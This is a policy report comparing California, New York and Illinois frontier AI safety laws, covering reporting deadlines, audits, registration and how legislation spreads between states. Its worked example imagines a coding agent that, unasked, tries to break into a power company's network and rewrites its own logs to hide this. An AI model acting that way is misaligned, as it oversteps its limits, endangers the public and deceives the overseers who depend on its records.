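New York and Illinois both based their frontier AI laws on California's SB 53 and copied its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and put a financial regulator in charge. Illinois adopted New York's deadline and fines, and restored the yearly independent audit that legislators had cut from both earlier bills.

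### New York's own bill

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the bill did not start out as a copy. His co-sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written a memo saying that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), amendments removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before the final vote. Bores's office thought state labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have done. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both cuts to the governor's later rewrite, but the bill that legislators passed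 in June had neither provision.

That June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Much like SB 1047, it required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, show the attorney general a nearly complete version on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

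The bill also barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

Some smaller models would also have counted as frontier models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. If a covered company had spent $8 million distilling its largest model, the smaller version would have been a frontier model too, because the minimum cost for distilled models was $5 million. This rule partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models, though it would still have missed a specialized model that a startup trained from scratch.

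Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of safety controls. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### The governor's counteroffer

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's proposed amendments to New York's bill copied California's SB 53 nearly verbatim. She treated them as her best offer, legislators would not accept them, and the two sides seemed to reach a stalemate. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text.

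When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she issued a memo saying the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill left "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" undefined, but the text that replaced it is no more specific about how safe a model has to be, because each developer sets its own thresholds.

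The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back several provisions before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The sponsors also secured a new state office and higher fines than California's for repeat violations. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that California's SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

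The final text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the rule on distilled models and the test based on computing costs. A developer whose own assessment finds a serious danger can still release the model if the developer's framework allows it and the developer publishes a summary of the assessment. The framework is therefore the only restraint on release, and the developer can rewrite it.

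By switching from computing costs to revenue, New York created the same gap as SB 53 for well-funded startups with few sales. City & State noted that the switch also favors Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. These companies must still report incidents, but the attorney general can fine only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a startup that did not report an incident would break the law without risking a fine.

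The promised second bill became law on March 27, 2026. New York State Senate (2026) repealed and replaced every section of the June version and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which works out to March 19, so the stricter version, with its release ban and $30 million fines, was apparently in force for eight days.

### New York's office and its powers

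The law creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which already takes reports of cyber incidents from the companies it regulates. Developers send the office their incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule, whereas California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule.

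The office can also write rules, which California's emergency office cannot do under SB 53. It may consider new reporting requirements, including what a company must disclose after an incident and whether developers must submit their frameworks. New York can therefore add disclosure duties without passing another law.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must register every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. It must name three contact people and its owners, which means everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent if the company is privately held, or at least 50 percent if it is publicly traded. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. A full year's fine would be $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The public list of registered companies may matter more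 than the fine, because it lets anyone check which companies have accepted that the law applies to them.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened the registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections, which are one of SB 53's main provisions. An engineer in New York who reports a danger depends on the state's general labor law for protection.

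### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois used what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, has California's whistleblower protections and looser wording on frameworks. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the fines and the registration duty from New York, though companies must renew their registration every year.

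The main addition is an audit. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying with the law's disclosure rules. These require it to have a framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, submit its internal risk summaries and make no misleading statements. The audit does not directly cover the deadlines for reporting incidents or the treatment of whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the act.

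No state body licenses the auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the next year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts few qualified candidates at first, because accounting firms may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

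The auditor can see any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

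Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer keep its redactions. An attorney general who suspects that a redacted page describes a violation would presumably have to sue to read it. SB 1047 and New York's June bill would both have given officials fuller access to safety documents.

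A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. An audit that finds problems brings no fine by itself, but a developer that ignores its own framework is breaking the law, so a finding that it did so gives the attorney general evidence. The act sets no date for the first report, and the public might not see one until at least late 2028.

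A missing audit will be easier to spot in Illinois than in New York City, because the state will have a list of registered developers. But neither the Illinois audits nor the city's hiring audits require a product to meet a set standard. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

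An audit could still have settled some of the disputes in California. An auditor of OpenAI would have had to say whether releasing three models without the risk tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework was a material deviation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which dates and questions outside researchers could examine. The Illinois act would require OpenAI to give an auditor whatever was reasonably necessary to check its promised safeguards.

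### Votes and company positions

*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026. All five opponents were Republicans, and the House vote was unanimous, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) for Capitol News Illinois. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

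OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, as it had when it opposed SB 1047, but its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market. A company that already expects to follow similar rules in California and New York has little to gain by opposing a third version.

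Anthropic's position had changed more. In 2024 it objected to the state enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modeled on aviation safety, with mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish their own reviews, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report after redacting it.

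The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet has a point when an auditor must decide whether a company is in "substantial" compliance with a vague promise, because the act refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards" and no such standards exist yet for frontier AI. The objection is weaker for checking whether a company ran a test it had promised, which is fairly objective.

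### One incident in three states

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Developers with full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
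| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
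| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Safety staff | None | Safety staff |
| State can add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes | No general power |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First yearly state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

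Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a coding agent has rewritten its own activity logs to hide repeated attempts to break into a power company's network. Nobody asked it to make these attempts, and no test was designed to provoke them. The engineers have good reason to believe that the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but they need until March 10 to confirm what happened.

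New York and Illinois must have their reports by noon on Thursday, March 4, while the investigation is still under way. California's deadline is March 16 if the company discovered the incident when it found the altered logs. The company might argue that it discovered the incident only on March 10, which would give it until March 25. If it waited until March 16 to report to all three states, it would be on time in California but 12 days late in the other two.

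In California, New York and Illinois, engineers who learn that an AI agent can still cut off a hospital's electricity have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

Reports under all three laws are exempt from public records requests, so the public would probably not learn of the incident through them. New York's office may share reports with other governments, so California officials could learn of the incident on March 4. Illinois officials may share reports with the state's governor, legislature and agencies, and with the federal government, but the act does not mention other states.

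The company could also conclude that it had caught the agent before it materially increased the risk. It would then not have to report in any of the three states, because their laws use the same definition. New York and Illinois copied the wording that California officials later read as excluding the Hugging Face attack. Under New York's June bill, the company would probably have had to report, because the bill covered a model acting without a user's request and required only evidence of an increased risk. New York's office may be able to close this gap by using its rulemaking power to require reports of near misses, though developers could argue that the legislature had already decided what they must report.

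### Auditors without audits

For years, California's legislators had proposed audit requirements and then removed them. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, lists those they cut from SB 53, from a bill on AI in health care and from two bills on companion chatbots. It suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and by what standards. Business groups had made the same point in a letter that described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

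On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to fill that gap. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 deals with organizations that assess AI risks. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

SB 813 was far more ambitious at first, as the versions summarized on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models as safe. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but a private certifier's mistake could have weakened a victim's case.

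Later versions dropped the certificates and the presumption. They proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which by June 2026 was to write two sets of standards, one for meeting state law and a tougher one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. TechNet warned of conflict with other states' plans, including the Ohio bill HB 628 and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5.

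The final law requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. They take the place of a commission and state-written safety standards, neither of which is in the final law. The agency must also set up working groups on standards, which partly addresses the Chamber's objection about expertise. Seven senators had voted against an earlier version, but the Senate approved the final one 37 to 0.

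The law expressly says that it does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. When someone sues over harm, a court may consider an audit done to a recognized standard but may not treat it as conclusive. This provision is all that remains of the original incentive.

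California will therefore approve auditors without requiring audits, while Illinois will do the reverse. A developer could partly solve this by hiring a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit, since the designation would help show the auditor's competence. The timing is awkward because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement starts. Newsom's September order to speed up work on the two laws could help.

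Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

### Bills that went nowhere

Few other states have followed, though Connecticut has adopted whistleblower rules. Tennessee's frontier bill lost most of its content. Utah legislators considered a frontier bill, HB 286, in 2026, but Utah had no comprehensive frontier law when Illinois became the third state with one in July.

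People in those states still benefit from some of the disclosures. For example, anyone in Utah can read a framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with California's law. But officials there have no right to the confidential incident reports and cannot use the three laws to fine a developer that breaks its promises.

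## Which rules spread from one law to the next?

New York and Illinois copied most of California's frontier law within a year, but no state has enacted the bias audit that New York City adopted in 2021. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others "policy diffusion", and they have studied why only some policies spread.

### Four ways a policy can spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms:

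- Learning: officials adopt a policy because it succeeded elsewhere, either in practice or politically.
- Competition: officials avoid a rule that might drive business to a neighbor without it, and favor one that pays off when neighbors share it.
- Imitation: officials copy a government they want to resemble, whatever the results. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did.
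- Pressure, which they call coercion: a higher level of government pushes a policy or blocks it.

A city that bans smoking after its neighbor does may have acted for any of these reasons. To separate them, Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn by how widely other cities in the state had adopted the rule, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects, and larger cities learned more and imitated less. The learning measure suits policies that clearly succeed, as smoking bans did. Nobody can yet call a state AI law a clear success, so counting adoptions would not show that legislators had learned anything.

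Governor Hochul agreed to California's wording in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so New York could not have based its decision on how the law worked in practice. When the Illinois Senate voted in May 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for less than five months, and its best-known result was an unresolved complaint about OpenAI. Legislators could learn more about the politics, since Newsom had signed the law and large developers were already publishing the documents it required.

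New York City's law is a better place to look for evidence that lawmakers learned from earlier results. Its audits had been running for almost three years when Connecticut passed SB 5, and researchers and New York's state comptroller had published discouraging findings. Connecticut adopted some of the city's notice rules but left out the audit. Employers had their own reasons to dislike audits, though, so the omission alone cannot show whether the findings or employers influenced lawmakers.

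Competition probably explains more of the difference between the two families of law. Governors Polis and Lamont feared that strict rules on automated decisions would put their states at a disadvantage. The frontier laws apply to any company whose models people in the state can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so a frontier developer would gain little by moving. Matching laws also let a developer write one set of documents. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit all three states' rules, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

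Imitation, or copying a state for its standing alone, is harder to detect. Other states might copy California this way because it is the largest state and home to most of the industry. But New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added an audit, and neither change would have been needed just to resemble California.

So far, pressure from higher levels of government has mostly affected cities. California and Illinois both bar their local governments from regulating frontier AI, while New York State's law does not address the issue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Local laws can also influence states. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden tested whether local antismoking laws made state action more likely (a snowball effect) or less likely by relieving demand for it (a pressure valve effect). New York City's audit requirement has not produced a snowball effect.

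### What each law kept, added or dropped

The table compares ten measures with the earlier ones they most resemble. "Kept" means that both measures have the rule, though the later version may be weaker and may not have been copied from the earlier one. "Added" means that the earlier measure lacked the rule or that the law has no close predecessor. "Dropped" means that only the earlier measure had the rule, and a dash means that neither did. Connecticut's act belongs to both families, so the table compares it with two laws.

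| Rule | Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | None | None | None | HB 2557 | SB 24-205 | SB 24-205 and SB 53 | None | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 53 |
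| Notice to the person | Added | Added | Added | Kept | Kept | Kept | – | – | – | – |
| Consent | Added | – | – | Dropped | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Explanation of how the tool works or why it led to a rejection | Added | – | Added | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | – | – | – | – |
| Human review | – | – | Added | – | Kept | Dropped | – | – | – | – |
| Impact or risk assessment | – | – | Added | – | Dropped | Dropped | Added | Kept | Kept | Kept |
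| Independent audit | – | Added | – | – | – | – | Added | Dropped | – | Added |
| Duty of care | – | – | Added | – | Dropped | Dropped | Added | Dropped | – | – |
| Private right of action for people harmed | – | – | – | Added | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cure period | – | – | – | – | Added | Added | – | – | – | – |
| Compute threshold | – | – | – | – | – | Kept | Added | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Revenue threshold | – | – | – | – | – | Kept | – | Added | Kept | Kept |
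| Published safety framework | – | – | – | – | – | Dropped | Added | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | – | – | – | – | – | Dropped | Added | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | – | – | – | Kept | Added | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Ability to shut a model down | – | – | – | – | – | – | Added | Dropped | – | – |

Notice is the only requirement that all six automated-decision laws share. Three measures followed one that included a duty of care, and all three dropped that duty. Only Illinois's 2024 law includes a right to sue, which came from the older civil rights act it amended. Rules that help companies have also spread. Texas, Colorado and Connecticut all settled on giving companies 60 days to fix a violation.

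### The 10^26 threshold

The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which models companies had to report to the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's law uses the same one. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill both paired it with a minimum training cost. President Trump had rescinded the order by June 2025, but states have continued to use its threshold.

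California kept the first test and changed the second. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, which legislators later raised to $500 million. New York and Illinois then copied California's whole definition, including a sentence that counts computing power used after the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it by reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and all three laws cover the model.

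The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations in its rules on general-purpose models, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the American one. Neither figure marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Computing thresholds appeal for practical reasons. SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, that outsiders can check, and that agree with federal ones. A company can easily apply a computing threshold before training, but the threshold is harder for outsiders to check because they usually have to estimate how much computing power a developer used.

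A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, even if no legislature changes it. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To cover fewer, California, New York and Illinois would each have to amend their own law.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The definition of a catastrophe changed several times before it settled. An early version of SB 1047, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models that could help cause mass casualties with a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks or autonomous crime. The final bill also counted mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but didn't specify how many deaths qualified. New York's June 2025 bill set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion, and SB 53 lowered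 the number of people to 50.

New York then replaced its own definition with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical wording but adds a separate section providing that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. An AI incident that cut a company's market value by $2 billion but destroyed nothing would therefore not meet the damage test. The Illinois General Assembly used California's definition without the section on shares, and Connecticut used the same figures for its whistleblower rules.

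The laws that copied the definition also copied its gaps. The vetoed bill, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal followed a chatbot's precise instructions, shut down a regional power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, SB 1047 would have treated that as a critical harm. The attack falls outside the definitions in all three frontier laws because a person was in charge.

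A bill can also borrow another bill's terms for an opposite purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, used SB 1047's terms "critical harms" and "safety and security protocol". It would have shielded a developer from liability for those harms if the developer had published a protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

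### How much copying have researchers measured?

The most detailed count is in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. They collected 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress. They compared these with three model bills, which are templates that an outside group writes for legislators to adapt. Their software split every text into sentences and scored how closely each pair of sentences matched. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences matched it at 80 percent or more.

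| Model bill | Written by | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress and four states |
| Workday's draft | Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Six states |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Four states |

That is at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the sample. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the drop in Workday matches. The short 2025 period probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because matches with the Lawyers' Committee text rose in the same months.

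The method misses some copying. Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the ten-sentence threshold, although its sponsor had received Workday's draft and a reporter had found nearly identical passages. Pham and colleagues analyzed only the latest version of each bill, and legislators may have rewritten borrowed sentences by then. They also searched only for copies of three templates, so their count would not include one state copying another's bill. The ACLU is not neutral, since it endorsed the federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee text.

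Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own state's failed bills or filing duplicates in the same session. Reuse across states and sessions was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on a sample of the same size and period, reports that copying between states mostly involves definitions. The three states' frontier laws fit this pattern, sharing nearly all their definitions but differing on audits, deadlines and fines.

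These low rates describe all AI bills, including many with little to copy. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) found 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and sorted them using a language model with human checks. About 62 percent were regulatory, and one in four only created task forces, studies or reports. The two older samples also ended before New York enacted California's text in 2026 and Illinois followed, so they leave out the clearest copying so far.

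Copying may be easier when no legislature has to vote. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares states' advice to schools and finds passages shared by West Virginia's guidance, Utah's guidance and a template from the education initiative TeachAI.

### Who carries the wording

Senator James Maroney's multistate group helped produce the Connecticut and Colorado bills. Maroney had earlier sponsored a Connecticut data privacy law that many states copied, partly with the same group's help, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues reported in *First major attempts to regulate AI face headwinds from all sides* that lawmakers from six states worked on the first major bills on AI discrimination, and that several of them argued for the bills together at a press conference.

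Companies used the same network. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's group on March 1, 2024, and Maroney told The Record he had considered Workday's model bill. The Record found language close to that model in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, its wording probably reached those states through other legislators or their bills. The Communications Workers of America, a union that opposes Workday's approach, lists 11 states with such bills in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) and offers its own template.

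One line copied from bill to bill limited the rules to software that was the "controlling factor" in a decision. An employer could avoid such a law by saying that a manager was in control, much as it can under New York City's rules. Workday argued that the law should treat decisions made by an informed person differently. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the line "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The phrase appeared in many bills, but that did not guarantee it would become law. Colorado's 2024 act used the broader term "substantial factor".

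A company can also influence a bill by offering its support. Workday endorsed California's bill on automated decisions after legislators removed a provision that would have let people sue, according to Fortune (2024).

Advocacy groups spread rules in similar ways. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but omits its chapter on data security. The frontier AI bills were connected partly through people, a link that can't be found by comparing their texts. The California Legislature (2025) lists the Secure AI Project as one of SB 53's three sponsors, and Scott Wisor of the same group later helped shape the Illinois bill.

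Illinois legislators had several bills to choose from in 2026. SB 3261 repeated passages from SB 53's introductory findings, Cunningham's bill offered the liability shield, and the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits with child safety plans for chatbots. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that where California and New York differed, SB 315 generally took the stronger version.

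### Does only disclosure spread?

DLA Piper describes the three frontier laws as favoring transparency over limits on what developers may build or release. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports a similar shift in employment rules, from bias audits toward notice.

Two duties to prevent harm were weakened between SB 1047 and SB 53. In place of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut their models down, and the final law dropped even that. The duty of care became a statement in SB 53's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York's amended law repeats that sentence, but findings only explain a law's purpose and are not enforceable.

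Illinois's audit requirement is the most obvious counterexample, and much of its wording matches the audit clause in SB 1047. Both texts require a yearly independent audit of compliance with "this section" and have the auditor assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The Illinois text also corrects an apparent slip in SB 1047, which had the lead auditor certify "the results of the auditor". The wording may have passed through other drafts first, but it shows that a vetoed bill can still supply text for a law.

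The same wording has a narrower scope in Illinois, where "this section" covers only the disclosure rules. In SB 1047, it included the duty of care, the shutdown rule and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The Illinois audit still fills a gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

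Colorado's human review rule is a stronger counterexample because review can change a decision, not just describe it. Legislators kept the rule in 2026 when they dropped the duty of care and impact assessments. Connecticut left out human review, but California's SB 947 and privacy rules provide for it in some cases. Illinois's 2024 civil rights law goes further by making employers liable for discriminatory results.

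Nor has every kind of disclosure spread, since Connecticut and Illinois's 2024 law kept notice but not explanations.

Existing practice better explains some of these differences. According to both SB 53's findings and New York's law, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A rule that requires what a company already does adds little work. Companies would have to do new work to explain each rejection to the person concerned, or to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

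Illinois required audits, with OpenAI and Anthropic in support, although audits were not an established practice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer may follow a federal standard instead of Illinois's law only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would work there.

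## What have Congress, the White House and the courts done about state AI laws?

States have been able to copy one another's AI laws partly because Congress has not stopped them. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025. President Trump then told federal agencies to challenge them, but by December 2026 those agencies had missed most of his deadlines and Congress had passed no law to replace the state ones.

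### What it takes to override a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt a state AI law by passing an act that explicitly overrides it or that imposes a rule companies cannot obey without breaking the state's. A federal agency can do the same with a regulation, but only if Congress gave it the power to regulate that subject. Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution itself, for example by restricting speech or placing too heavy a burden on trade between states.

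An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials, and states do not have to obey it. A week after Trump issued his order on state AI laws, the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) noted that the state laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

An older federal law can be enough to block a state AI law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to block deceptive AI-made election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress has passed nothing comparable on hiring software or frontier models, so opponents of state laws on those subjects have few federal rules to cite.

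### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The ban would have covered Colorado's 2024 act and New York City's hiring audit law, and the bill included no federal rules to replace them.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the bill's provisions must concern federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet service. His text added $500 million, or 1.2 percent, to the program and attached the AI condition to it.

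Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition could affect every state in the program. Under her reading, the government could withdraw money it had already committed to a state and grant it again with the AI condition attached, forcing the state to choose between its broadband money and its AI laws. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new money.

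Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose any federal ban on state AI laws, according to Weaver and Cease's review of the year's state enforcement. The final defense bill did not include a ban.

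### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11. It objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it claims might force AI models to produce false results. It calls on the administration to work with Congress on a single national standard and directs agencies to act against "onerous" state laws in the meantime.

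| Step | Agency | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department joined xAI's Colorado lawsuit in April |
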